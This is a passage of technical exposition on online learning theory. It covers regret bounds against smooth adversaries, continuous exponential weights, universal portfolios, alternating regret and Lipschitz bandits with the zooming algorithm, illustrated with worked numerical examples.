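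$$\sqrt{Td\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}}+d\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma},$$

apart from doubly logarithmic factors. They also construct, for every $d$ and $\sigma$ with $d\sigma\le1$, a class on which no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{Td\ln(1/(d\sigma))}$. For thresholds $d=1$, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln(T/\sigma)}$.

The learner replaces the class of experts with a finite set of representatives, such that every expert disagrees with its representative on a region of uniform probability at most $\epsilon$. A smooth adversary's input falls in any given region with probability at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. But there are infinitely many regions, and an adaptive adversary could look for one that happens to contain many of its past inputs.

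Haghtalab and colleagues rule this out by treating the adversary's inputs as part of a larger collection of independent ones. Suppose the adversary draws an input uniformly from a set $S$ of probability $\sigma$. Drawing $k$ points uniformly from the whole space and picking at random one that lands in $S$ gives an input with the same distribution. This fails only if no point lands in $S$, which has probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. For $\sigma=0.01$ and $k=2{,}000$, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 rounds is about 0.00002. If no round fails, the adversary's $T$ inputs all belong to a collection of $kT$ independent uniform points. Each region then contains at most as many inputs as points of the collection, and ordinary VC theory limits the number of those points.

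Block and colleagues extend the result to real-valued experts, for which regret again exceeds the rate for independent data only by logarithmic factors. The computation is harder, and their fast algorithm for yes-or-no experts, which solves one optimisation problem per round, has regret of order $\sqrt{dT\ln T/\sigma}$, with $1/\sigma$ now outside the logarithm. They prove that the running time must depend at least polynomially on $1/\sigma$ for any learner that relies on such an optimisation routine and must commit to one of the original experts before seeing the input.

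The learner also has to know the distribution that defines smoothness. Block and colleagues show that without this knowledge, thresholds still force a regret of $T/2$ as long as $T\le1/\sigma$. The adversary can bisect as before, and the unknown base distribution can be uniform on the $T$ humidities it ends up using. Choosing one of them with certainty has density $T$ relative to that distribution, which the definition permits when $T\le1/\sigma$. Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues (2026) report in *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* that, for longer games, later papers by Blanchard and by Block and colleagues obtain regret bounds in terms of the VC dimension without requiring the learner to know the distribution.

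Di Gregorio and colleagues study a broker who trades between a new buyer and a new seller each day. Each of the broker's options is a rule that uses the two parties' valuations to determine whether they trade and what each pays or receives. These rules correspond to curves in a square, a much larger set than an interval of prices. Against an unrestricted adversary, no broker can guarantee sublinear regret. If the pairs of valuations come from $\sigma$-smooth distributions, exponential weights on a grid of rules achieves regret of order $T^{2/3}$. A method that combines grids of several resolutions achieves regret of order $\tfrac1\sigma\sqrt T\ln T$ under the same condition, but its running time grows exponentially in $\sqrt T$.

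In that problem, smoothness limits how much expected profit can differ between similar rules. It has the same effect for the seller of song downloads. If the most a customer will pay has density at most $1/\sigma$, raising the price by $\delta$ loses the sale with probability at most $\delta/\sigma$, so expected revenue is a Lipschitz function of the price.

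## Exponential weights over a continuous set

Exponential weights can work on an interval even though each single point, including the best one, has zero weight. The points near the best one together have positive weight, and if losses change little over short distances, those points do almost as well. Krichene, Balandat and colleagues (2015), in *The Hedge Algorithm on a Continuum*, use this to prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ for Lipschitz losses under full feedback.

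### Comparing with a small region

Let the options form a compact set $S$ in $n$ dimensions. In round $t$ the learner draws an option from the density

$$p_t(s)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(s)}}{\int_S e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(u)}\,du},$$

which is uniform in the first round. Suppose that each round's loss lies between 0 and $M$ and is a Lipschitz function of the option with constant $L$. ($L$ without a subscript is this constant, while $L_t(s)$ is still the total loss of option $s$.) The proof builds on the earlier bound on quantile regret, which compares the learner with a share of the options instead of the best one.

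1. Let $s^*$ be the best option in hindsight, and let $A$ be a region of $S$ that contains $s^*$, has diameter $\delta$ and makes up a share $V$ of the volume. In each round, an option in $A$ loses at most $L\delta$ more than $s^*$.
2. A share $V$ of the options therefore has a total loss of at most $L_T(s^*)+TL\delta$. The learner's expected total loss exceeds this by at most $\frac1\eta\ln\frac1V+\frac{\eta M^2T}{8}$, which is the quantile bound for losses up to $M$.
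3. The regret relative to $s^*$ is therefore at most
$$TL\delta+\frac1\eta\ln\frac1V+\frac{\eta M^2T}{8}.$$
4. If $S$ is convex with diameter $D$, shrink the whole set towards $s^*$ by a factor $\varepsilon$. Convexity keeps the shrunken copy inside $S$. Its diameter is $\varepsilon D$ and its share of the volume is $\varepsilon^n$.
5. With $\varepsilon=1/T$ the first term is $LD$ and the second is $n\ln T/\eta$. The best learning rate is $\eta=\sqrt{8n\ln T/T}/M$, which gives

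$$R_T\le M\sqrt{\frac{nT\ln T}{2}}+LD .$$

Apart from $LD$, this is the bound for $N=T^n$ experts. With $M=LD=1$ and 10,000 rounds, it is about 216 in one dimension and 680 in ten. The region $A$ appears only in the proof, but its size affects the learning rate, and the scaling factor $1/T$ is convenient but not optimal. Using 0.0015 in one dimension and 0.005 in ten, with $\eta$ tuned to match, lowers the bounds to about 195 and 565. If the learner doesn't know the horizon, it can use a learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$, which multiplies the leading term by $\sqrt2$, as in the finite case.

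Steep losses raise the bound only modestly if the learner knows their Lipschitz constant $L$. With $M=D=1$ and $L=10^6$, shrinking by $1/(LT)$ keeps the first term at 1, and the bound in one dimension rises only to about 340. However, no Lipschitz constant covers a jump in the loss. If the Lipschitz condition fails in $k$ rounds, those rounds add at most $kM$ to the bound, which is minor for small $k$ but makes the bound linear in $T$ when $k$ is a fixed fraction of $T$. The threshold example violates the condition every day, since an expert's loss jumps by 1 where its threshold passes the day's humidity.

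### A seller who learns every limit

The revenue from a song download also jumps, because a price just above the customer's limit earns nothing. The proof still works because it needs good prices on only one side of the best price $s^*$, whereas in the threshold game the adversary creates bad experts on both sides of the best one. Every customer who buys at $s^*$ also buys at a slightly lower price, so the prices from $s^*-1/T$ to $s^*$ earn at most $1/T$ less per customer than $s^*$, or at most 1 less over the whole game. These prices make up a share $1/T$ of the interval. (If $s^*$ is below $1/T$, the best price earns less than 1 in total, so the regret is also less than 1.) A seller who sees every customer's limit therefore has expected regret of at most 216 over 10,000 customers, whatever their limits.

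For the three customers with limits 0.80, 0.55 and 0.90, and the earlier learning rate of $4\ln2$, the density after the third customer is as follows.

| Price $p$ | Revenue from the three customers | Density proportional to | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.55 | $3p$ | $2^{12p}$ | 0.48 |
| above 0.55, up to 0.80 | $2p$ | $2^{8p}$ | 0.47 |
| above 0.80, up to 0.90 | $p$ | $2^{4p}$ | 0.04 |
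| above 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |

The density has its highest peaks at the prices 0.55 and 0.80, which would have earned 1.65 and 1.60. It falls by a factor of more than four just above 0.55. Drawing a price from this density is easy because each piece of it is an exponential function and $t$ customers create at most $t+1$ pieces.

### Uniform fatness

Step 4 uses convexity only to find a region around $s^*$ with enough volume. Krichene and colleagues replace convexity with a weaker condition. A set is $v$-uniformly fat if every point lies in a convex subset with at least a fraction $v$ of the set's volume. The proof then shrinks the convex subset containing $s^*$ instead of the whole set, and $n\ln T$ becomes $n\ln T+\ln(1/v)$. An L-shaped region of three equal squares has $v=2/3$, since every point lies in a rectangle of two squares. Over 10,000 rounds with $M=1$, this raises the leading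 term from 303 to 307. A uniformly fat set need not be connected, since two separate intervals of equal length have $v=1/2$.

A set with an isolated point violates the condition, and the rule can fail on it. Suppose the options are the interval $[0,1]$ and the point 2. A loss that is 1 on the interval and 0 at the point 2 is Lipschitz, but a uniform density never selects that point, so the regret is $T$. Giving the isolated point positive probability at the start fixes this. A curve in the plane has the same problem because its area is zero. The learner can instead describe each position on the curve by a single number and run the rule on an interval of those numbers.

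Krichene and colleagues left open whether algorithms need fatness for sublinear regret. Step 3 shows that exponential weights does not need it. Since $S$ is compact, finitely many balls of radius $r/2$ cover it for any $r>0$. If the starting distribution gives each of them positive probability, every ball of radius $r$ around a point of $S$ has at least some probability $v(r)>0$. With $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, the regret per round is then at most $2Lr$ plus terms that vanish as $T$ grows, and $r$ can be arbitrarily small.

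Thinness affects the rate. Consider the region between the horizontal axis and the curve $y=x^2$ for $x$ from 0 to 1. It is not uniformly fat, because any convex subset that contains the tip at the origin lies on the axis and has no area. The part within a small distance $r$ of the tip makes up about $r^3$ of the area, compared with order $r^2$ for the part within $r$ of an interior point. When the tip is the best option, the logarithm in the bound is therefore about $3\ln T$, as if the region had three dimensions.

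### The same guarantee from a grid

A learner could also divide $S$ into small cells, pick one option from each, and run ordinary exponential weights on this finite list. On the interval $[0,1]$ with $M=L=1$, 10,000 equally spaced points give a bound of about 215, because the best point is within 0.00005 of one of them. In general, cells with diameter of order $1/\sqrt T$ are small enough for Krichene and colleagues to obtain the same rate as with the continuous rule.

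The continuous rule differs from a grid in its computation. In a ten-dimensional cube, a grid with 100 positions along each axis has $10^{20}$ points. The continuous rule only requires drawing from its density, which is sometimes simple. If every loss is a convex quadratic function, the density is a normal distribution restricted to $S$, and the learner stores a mean and a covariance matrix, whose sizes do not grow with $T$.

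Krichene and colleagues simulated this case on a non-convex region of the plane with $v=0.273$. For each learning rate, they ran 2,500 simulations of 10,000 rounds with random quadratic losses. Regret stayed far below the bound, as expected when the losses are not chosen adversarially. Learning rates larger than the theoretically best one gave lower regret.

### Exp-concave losses

If $S$ is convex and the losses are $\eta$-exp-concave, the learner can play the mean of the density,

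$$x_t=\int_S s\,p_t(s)\,ds,$$

and its regret grows only logarithmically. Jensen's inequality removes the term $\eta M^2T/8$, as it did for finitely many experts. Exp-concavity also takes over the job of the Lipschitz condition. Every point of the shrunken copy has the form $(1-\varepsilon)s^*+\varepsilon u$ for some $u$ in $S$. Since $e^{-\eta\ell_t}$ is concave and non-negative,

$$e^{-\eta\ell_t((1-\varepsilon)s^*+\varepsilon u)}\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(s^*)} .$$

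Over $T$ rounds the weight at each point of the copy is thus at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ times the weight at $s^*$. With $\varepsilon=1/(T+1)$ this factor is at least $1/e$, so

$$R_T\le\frac{1+n\ln(T+1)}{\eta} .$$

The proof doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or an upper limit on the losses. For a forecaster competing with the best constant forecast in $[0,1]$ under square loss, with $\eta=1/2$, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 20, whereas the Lipschitz argument gives a bound of more than 200.

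*Online learning with exponential weights in metric spaces* (Paris, 2021) traces the shrinking argument to Blum and Kalai, who used it in 1999 to analyse portfolios. Hazan, Agarwal and Kale extended it in 2007 to all exp-concave losses and obtained a nearly identical bound, $(2+n\ln T)/\eta$.

With logarithmic loss, the learner can mix the forecasts instead of the options. The set of options then need not be convex, because a mixture of probability forecasts is always a valid forecast. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) states that, for any starting distribution $\pi$ and any distribution $q$, this method's regret relative to the average loss under $q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, which does not grow with $T$ when $q$ is fixed.

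### Universal portfolios

Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, published in 1991, is the oldest example of the continuous rule. An investor divides money among $d$ assets. A constantly rebalanced portfolio $x$ restores the same proportions at the start of each day. If $w_t$ lists the factors by which the assets' prices change on day $t$, the portfolio's wealth changes by a factor of $\langle w_t,x\rangle$. The loss is $-\ln\langle w_t,x\rangle$, so regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the best portfolio's final wealth to the investor's.

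Here $e^{-\ell_t(x)}=\langle w_t,x\rangle$ is linear in $x$, so the loss is exp-concave with $\eta=1$. The weight of a portfolio is then the wealth it would have accumulated. Playing the mean of the density is equivalent to dividing the starting money equally among all rebalanced portfolios and never moving money between them, so the investor's final wealth is the average of theirs.

Suppose one asset is cash and the other is a share whose price doubles on odd days and halves on even days. Holding either asset gains nothing over two days. A portfolio rebalanced to half cash and half shares each morning grows by a factor of $1.5\times0.75=1.125$ every two days, and by a factor of 3.25 over 20 days. The universal portfolio grows by the average factor over all constantly rebalanced portfolios, which is 2.34, so its regret is $\ln(3.25/2.34)\approx0.33$.

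Cover's general bound is $(d-1)\ln(T+1)$, which is 3.04 in this example. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) compares it with a lower bound of about $\frac{d-1}{2}\ln\frac{\pi T}{d}$ that holds for every investor, so Cover's bound is optimal up to a constant factor. For two assets over 10,000 days, Cover's bound guarantees at least 1/10,001 of the best portfolio's final wealth, which means a daily growth rate less than 0.1 percentage points below that portfolio's.

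Statisticians now use the same formula to combine evidence as it arrives. In *Always-On Experimentation* (2026), each observation yields a non-negative number $e_i$, and a bettor who stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of their wealth on it multiplies that wealth by $1-\lambda+\lambda e_i$. Staking the average of all fractions, each weighted by the wealth it would have produced so far, keeps regret against the best fixed $\lambda$ sublinear, which is enough for the paper's notion of log-optimality.

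The logarithmic rate depends on the benchmark being fixed. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2026) compares the investor with an arbitrary sequence of changing portfolios and shows that exp-concavity then generally gives no advantage. If the gradients of the losses are bounded, regret of order $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$ is still possible, where $P_T$ is the total distance the benchmark moves. The paper's method combines exponential weights with fixed-share.

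### Regularisers other than entropy

The continuous rule belongs to a family called dual averaging, which applies the kind of minimisation behind Tsallis-INF to densities. The learner chooses the density $p$ that minimises

$$\int_S L_{t-1}(s)\,p(s)\,ds+\frac1\eta\psi(p),$$

where the regulariser $\psi$ penalises concentrated densities. Relative entropy with respect to the uniform distribution again gives exponential weights. For other choices of $\psi$ the proof follows the same steps, with $\psi$ of a density concentrated near $s^*$ in place of $\ln(1/V)$.

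This replacement can make the penalty for concentrating on a small region much larger. One example in *Dual Averaging on Compactly-Supported Distributions And Application to No-Regret Learning* (Krichene, 2015) is the squared regulariser $\psi(p)=\frac12\int p^2-\frac12$, with $S$ scaled to have volume 1. The learner then subtracts $\eta$ times the total loss from a constant and sets negative values to zero, so poor options get no probability. A uniform density on a region of volume $V$ has entropy penalty $\ln(1/V)$ but squared penalty $(1/V-1)/2$. For a region of diameter $\varepsilon$, the entropy penalty is about $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while the squared penalty is of order $\varepsilon^{-n}$.

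The region therefore cannot shrink as fast, and the regret bound is of order $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$. This is $T^{2/3}$ in one dimension and $T^{11/12}$ in ten. With entropy, the dimension does not appear in the exponent because the penalty for concentrating on a small region grows only logarithmically as the region shrinks.

Dual averaging also works with noisy feedback. In *Online Non-Convex Optimization with Imperfect Feedback*, Héliou, Martin and colleagues (2020) show that regret is still of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner observes an estimate of the whole loss function that is correct on average and has bounded mean square. They also analyze bandit feedback, where the exponent of $T$ in the regret bound depends on the dimension.

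Another benchmark is the best option in each round. In general, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against it, but the benchmark becomes useful when the losses change slowly. If $V_T$ is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any option's loss, the regret is of order $T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}$. With 10,000 rounds and a total change of 10, this expression is about 1,000.

### Curved spaces

Some sets of options, such as sets of covariance matrices under suitable distances, have no natural straight lines. Paris extends the exp-concave bound to spaces in which a shortest path connects any two points. In these spaces, a loss is exp-concave if $e^{-\eta\ell_t}$ is concave along every such path. The barycentre replaces the mean, and is the point with the smallest expected squared distance to a random draw from the density. The proof requires that barycentres exist and satisfy a version of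 Jensen's inequality, which holds in many but not all such spaces.

The proof shrinks the set towards $s^*$ by moving every point along a shortest path. In spaces of dimension $n$ with non-negative curvature, the shrunken copy keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon^n$ of the volume, as in flat space, and the bound of Hazan, Agarwal and Kale is unchanged. In negatively curved spaces, volume grows faster with distance, so the copy keeps a smaller fraction and the bound has an extra term. This term does not grow with $T$ if the space has finite diameter. For bounded losses that are merely convex along shortest paths, Paris obtains regret of order $\sqrt{nT\ln T}$.

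### Drawing from the density

The regret bounds assume that the learner can draw from $p_t$ exactly or compute its mean. Doing either may be the hardest part of the problem. After 10,000 rounds with $\eta\approx0.086$, the tuned rate for one dimension, an option whose average loss is 0.1 above the minimum has about $e^{-86}$ times the density of the best option. A sampler therefore has to find where the total loss is near its minimum, and no efficient method does this for general non-convex losses in many dimensions.

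Convex losses make the density log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave. *Efficient Sampling from Time-Varying Log-Concave Distributions* (Narayanan and Rakhlin, 2013) uses a random walk to sample from such densities. The walk proposes a normally distributed step from the current point, with a shape that follows the local geometry of $S$ so that steps near the boundary rarely land outside $S$. It then accepts or rejects the step so that, in the long run, it visits points in proportion to $p_t$.

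Since the density changes little from one round to the next, the walk can continue from its last position, and under suitable conditions one step per round is enough. The proof that one step suffices requires a convex set. In a nonconvex set shaped like a dumbbell, with two large parts joined by a narrow passage, a local walk can stay in one part for a long time. A density with two separated peaks causes the same difficulty.

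Even for convex losses, evaluating the sum of $t$ unrelated loss functions takes time that grows with $t$. *Online Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (2019) reports that all earlier samplers with guarantees in its setting took computing time that grew polynomially with the round number $t$.

Faster methods for portfolios avoid sampling. The algorithm in *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (Luo, Wei and Zheng, 2018) takes time of order $Td^{2.5}$ per round, but its regret bound is of order $d^2(\ln T)^4$ instead of $d\ln T$. For ten assets and 10,000 days, these expressions are about 720,000 and 92. The algorithm in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* has regret of order $d\ln(T+d)$ and takes time of order $d^2T+d^3$ per round, apart from logarithmic factors.

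### Following a perturbed leader

A learner with non-convex losses can replace the sampler with an optimisation routine. Follow the perturbed leader draws a random vector $\sigma$ whose coordinates have an exponential distribution with mean $1/\eta$, and plays the option that minimises

$$L_{t-1}(x)-\langle\sigma,x\rangle .$$

*Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (2018) analysed this rule for non-convex losses and obtained regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) improved the rate to $\sqrt T$ in *Online Non-Convex Learning*.

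The argument is easiest to see on an interval of length $D$. Increasing $\sigma$ favours larger values of $x$, so it can only move the minimiser to the right. Adding one more loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ moves the minimiser no further than changing $\sigma$ by slightly more than $L$ would. When $\eta$ is small, such a shift hardly changes the distribution of $\sigma$, so the learner's choice moves by only order $\eta LD$ per round on average. Over $T$ rounds this adds order $\eta L^2DT$ to the regret, while the perturbation itself adds order $D/\eta$. With the best $\eta$, the total is of order $LD\sqrt T$.

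In $n$ dimensions, the bound for the perturbed leader is of order $n^{3/2}LD\sqrt T$, where $D$ is the largest difference in any one coordinate and $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of total coordinate change. Losses can then vary by up to $nLD$. Substituting this range for $M$ in the exponential weights bound gives $n^{3/2}LD\sqrt{T\ln T/2}$, which is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

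In every round, the routine has to find an approximate global minimum of a non-convex function, with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ in the total loss. Suggala and Netrapalli consider this reasonable because simple methods such as stochastic gradient descent often seem to find good solutions in practice. Their guarantee doesn't cover a routine that gets stuck in a local minimum. They also show that no deterministic algorithm can have sublinear regret for non-convex losses, which rules out playing the mean of a density, since that is deterministic.

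### Alternating regret

In August 2026, two independent papers found the minimax rate for a different benchmark, under which a version of exponential weights on a convex set has only logarithmic regret even when the losses are not exp-concave. Alternating regret counts each loss twice, at the decision made before the learner saw it and at the next decision:

$$\max_{u\in S}\ \sum_{t=1}^T\big(\ell_t(x_t)+\ell_t(x_{t+1})-2\ell_t(u)\big).$$

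The definition comes from games in which two players take turns. Each player chooses a new strategy in response to the opponent's latest move, and that strategy is played against both that move and the opponent's next one. Hait, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization*, note that programs for solving large games such as poker have the players take turns by default because this speeds up convergence.

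Hait and colleagues showed that ordinary exponential weights have alternating regret of order $T^{1/3}(\ln N)^{2/3}$ against $N$ experts. In the standard analysis, each round adds a term of order $\eta$ to the regret. Alternating regret counts each loss again after the update, which cancels most of this term and leaves order $\eta^2$ per round. Balancing $\eta^2T$ against $\ln N/\eta$ gives the exponent 1/3. For bounded convex losses on an $n$-dimensional convex set, continuous exponential weights have alternating regret of order $n^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed learning rate, exponential weights cannot do better than order $T^{1/3}$.

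*Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) and *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) prove that the minimax alternating regret for $N$ experts is of order $\ln N$, for any number of rounds. With losses between $-1$ and $1$, their upper bounds are $10\ln N$ and $8\ln N$, or about 23 and 18 for ten experts.

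Both algorithms exploit the fact that the learner already knows half of what it will be charged for. Regrouping the sum shows that decision $x_t$ faces the loss $\ell_{t-1}+\ell_t$, whose first part is known. Zhang's learner computes ordinary exponential weights $q$ from these combined losses and then plays

$$p(i)=q(i)\big[1-4\eta c(i)-2\eta^2(c(i)^2-H)\big],\qquad \eta=\tfrac1{10}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is expert $i$'s latest loss minus the average loss under $q$, and $H$ is the variance of the latest loss under $q$. Suppose one of two experts loses $-1$ in the first round and the other loses 1. The ordinary weights are then 0.55 and 0.45, but the learner plays 0.75 and 0.25, putting more weight on the expert that has just done well because it counts the same loss again.

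The proof subtracts $2\eta$ times the variance of the latest loss from the usual logarithm of the total weight. The learner's loss in each round is then at most the decrease in this corrected quantity. The corrections cancel between successive rounds, so only $\ln N/\eta$ remains.

On a continuous convex set, integrals replace the sums, and the learner plays either the mean of the corrected density or a random draw from it. The comparison with a shrunken copy of the set works here without a Lipschitz condition, because a convex loss with values between $-1$ and 1 rises by at most $2\varepsilon$ between $s^*$ and any point of the copy. The resulting bound is of order

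$$n\ln\left(1+\frac Tn\right).$$

Both papers construct convex sets on which no learner can do better. In the construction on a two-dimensional disk, the adversary moves the best point in smaller and smaller steps over longer and longer periods. On the order of $\ln T$ periods fit into $T$ rounds, and each adds a constant amount of regret. For linear losses on a polytope, such as a square or a cube, Tao and Zheng obtain a regret bound of $8\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of corners, so the regret does not grow with $T$.

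If both players in a two-player zero-sum game have low alternating regret, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of alternating regret divided by $T$. In other two-player games, play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player would gain on average by committing to one action. The new bounds make both equilibrium errors of order $1/T$ when each player has finitely many actions. Hait and colleagues did not know how to extend the argument for non-zero-sum games to more than two players. Zhang reports that later papers reach order $1/T$ for any fixed number of players when everyone moves simultaneously.

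## Lipschitz bandits on a continuous set

When losses are Lipschitz and the learner sees the whole loss function each round, regret on an interval is of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss at the point it chose. The Lipschitz condition still makes sublinear regret possible, but the rate is $T^{2/3}$ on an interval and gets worse quickly as the dimension grows.

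Let the arms be the points of $[0,1]$, and let arm $x$ have mean reward $\mu(x)$. The learner knows a constant $L$ with $|\mu(x)-\mu(y)|\le L|x-y|$ for all arms $x$ and $y$. Rajeev Agrawal introduced this problem as the continuum-armed bandit in 1995.

### The uniform mesh

The simplest method divides the interval into $K$ equal cells, keeps one arm from each, and runs a finite-arm algorithm on those. This has two costs. The best arm on the mesh can be worse than the best arm overall by up to $L/K$ per round, or $LT/K$ in total. Learning which of the $K$ arms is best costs order $\sqrt{KT}$. The two are equal when

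$$K=L^{2/3}T^{1/3},$$

and each is then $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds and $L=1$, this means 100 arms and about 10,000 for each cost. Ten arms would lower the learning cost to about 3,200 but raise the rounding cost to 100,000. With 1,000 arms the costs are about 31,600 and 1,000.

With UCB1 as the finite-arm algorithm, the bound has an extra logarithmic factor. Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, uses MOSS instead and obtains a bound of $28L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, without the logarithmic factor. This bound is 280,000 in the example, so the order of growth is only a rough guide to the size of the guarantee.

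The seller of song downloads can use a mesh without any Lipschitz condition because, as under full feedback, a slightly lower price loses no sales, so rounding down to the mesh costs at most $1/K$ per customer. Over a million customers, EXP3 on 100 prices has a regret of at most about 30,300 relative to the best of those prices, and rounding adds at most 10,000. A seller who sees only whether each customer buys can therefore expect to earn at most about 0.04 euros less per customer than the best price in the interval would earn, for any sequence of limits that an adversary fixes in advance.

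In the cube $[0,1]^d$, a mesh with spacing $\varepsilon$ has about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ arms. With $L=1$ the two costs are of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon^{-d}T}$ and $\varepsilon T$. They balance at $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the regret is of order

$$T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}} .$$

The calculation uses only the number of cells at each scale, so the same rate holds, up to logarithmic factors, for every metric space of covering dimension $d$, as Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013) prove in *Bandits and experts in metric spaces*. The covering dimension need not be a whole number.

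Regret per round falls like $T^{-1/(d+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the following numbers of rounds bring it down to 0.1 and 0.01.

| Dimension | Exponent of $T$ | Rounds for 0.1 | Rounds for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | $10^3$ | $10^6$ |
| 2 | 0.750 | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| 5 | 0.857 | $10^7$ | $10^{14}$ |
| 10 | 0.917 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{24}$ |

With full feedback the exponent stays at 1/2 in every dimension.

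### A bump hidden in one cell

Robert Kleinberg showed in 2004 that no learner can improve on the exponent $2/3$ for the interval. A simple version of the argument uses rewards of 0 or 1 and $L=1$. Every arm has mean $1/2$ except in one of $K$ cells, where the mean rises with slope 1 to a peak of $1/2+\varepsilon$ at the centre. The bump exactly fills its cell if $\varepsilon=1/(2K)$.

A learner gains nothing by playing away from the centres. We can use any learner for the interval to play a $K$-armed problem in which one arm has mean $1/2+\varepsilon$ and the others have mean $1/2$. Whenever the learner picks a point $x$ in a cell with centre $c$, we pull that cell's arm. We pass the reward on to the learner with probability $\max(0, 1-|x-c|/\varepsilon)$, and otherwise pass on the result of a fair coin flip. The learner's rewards then have the same distribution as on the interval, and the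 arm pulled has at least as high a mean as $x$. The learner's regret on the interval is therefore at least this strategy's regret on the $K$-armed problem.

The lower bound for finitely many arms applies here. Detecting an advantage of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls in each cell. With 100 cells the bump has height 0.005, so the learner would need about 40,000 pulls per cell, or four million in total. In a million rounds it will probably miss the bump, and the earlier comparison of $K+1$ worlds gives a regret of at least about 2,450. With $K$ cells, the search takes order $K^3$ rounds. If $K$ is near $T^{1/3}$, the search takes about as long as the game, and the regret is of order $\varepsilon T$, or $T^{2/3}$.

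### Zooming

In practice, the maximum of a reward function is rarely this hard to find, and a uniform mesh is as fine around bad arms as around good ones. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2008) introduced the zooming algorithm, which refines the mesh mainly where rewards are high. From here on, distances include the factor $L$, so the mean rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them.

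The algorithm runs in phases of $2^i$ rounds and starts afresh in each one. It keeps a finite set of active arms. If it has pulled an active arm $v$ on $n(v)$ occasions in the current phase, the arm's confidence radius is

$$r(v)=\sqrt{\frac{8i}{2+n(v)}} .$$

With probability at least $1-4^{-i}$, the average reward of each arm stays within this radius of its mean throughout the phase. An active arm covers all arms closer to it than its radius. Each round has two steps.

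1. If the active arms leave some arm uncovered, activate that arm.
2. Play the active arm with the highest index $\hat\mu(v)+2r(v)$, where $\hat\mu(v)$ is its average reward.

The radius $r(v)$ measures both the uncertainty about the mean of $v$ and the size of the neighbourhood that $v$ represents. While the learner knows the mean of $v$ only to within $r(v)$, it has little reason to try other arms within distance $r(v)$ of $v$.

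Suppose the first active price is 0.50 in a phase of about a million rounds ($i=20$) on the interval with $L=1$. Its radius starts at 8.9 and reaches 0.5 after 638 pulls. The price then no longer covers 0 and 1, and the learner activates one of them. Shrinking the radius to 0.1 takes about 16,000 pulls, so a price acquires close neighbours only if the learner plays it often.

The regret bound follows from the index. One radius in it allows for error in the average, and the second allows for the difference between $v$ and the arms it covers. Some active arm covers the best arm, so the highest index is at least the best mean $\mu^*$. If the learner plays $v$, then

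$$\mu^*\le\hat\mu(v)+2r(v)\le\mu(v)+3r(v),$$

and the gap $\Delta(v)$ is at most $3r(v)$. This limits the number of pulls of $v$ to order $\ln T/\Delta(v)^2$, as in the proof for UCB1. The radius shrinks slightly after each pull, but $\Delta(v)\le4r(v)$ still holds for every active arm at all times.

That inequality also gives a lower bound on the distance between active arms. A newly activated arm lies outside the radius of each older active arm $u$, so its distance from $u$ is at least $\Delta(u)/4$. Two active arms with gaps between $r/2$ and $r$ are therefore more than $r/8$ apart, so a set of diameter $r/8$ contains at most one such arm.

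The zooming dimension is the smallest $d$ such that, for every $r$ between 0 and 1, at most $Cr^{-d}$ sets of diameter $r/8$ cover all arms with gaps between $r/2$ and $r$. Here $C$ is a constant. Each active arm in this range gets order $\ln T/r^2$ pulls and loses at most $r$ in each, so together these arms add order $C r^{-(d+1)}\ln T$ to the regret. Summing over all gaps down to some $\rho$, and allowing a loss of $\rho T$ for better arms, gives after balancing

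$$R_T=O\left((C\ln T)^{\frac{1}{d+2}}\,T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\right).$$

This bound has the same form as the bound for the mesh, but $d$ is now the zooming dimension, which never exceeds the covering dimension. The learner does not need to know the zooming dimension.

If the mean reward falls in proportion to the distance from a single best arm, the zooming dimension is 0. On the interval, the arms with gaps between $r/2$ and $r$ form two pieces of length $r/2$, and eight sets cover them for every $r$. Regret is therefore of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

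If the gap grows quadratically around a smooth, rounded peak, the zooming dimension is $d/2$ in $d$ dimensions. For example, if customers' limits are uniform on $[0,1]$, a price $p$ earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so the best price is 0.50 and the gap is $(p-0.5)^2$. Prices with gaps up to $r$ lie within $\sqrt r$ of the best price. Covering them with sets of diameter $r/8$ takes order $\sqrt r/r=r^{-1/2}$ sets, so the zooming dimension is 1/2. This lowers the exponent in the seller's regret from 2/3 to 3/5, and the order of regret over a million customers from 10,000 to about 4,000.

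The proof uses the Lipschitz condition only to compare the best arm with the active arm that covers it. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out in the later version, the condition need not hold between two suboptimal arms, and the measure of distance may violate the triangle inequality.

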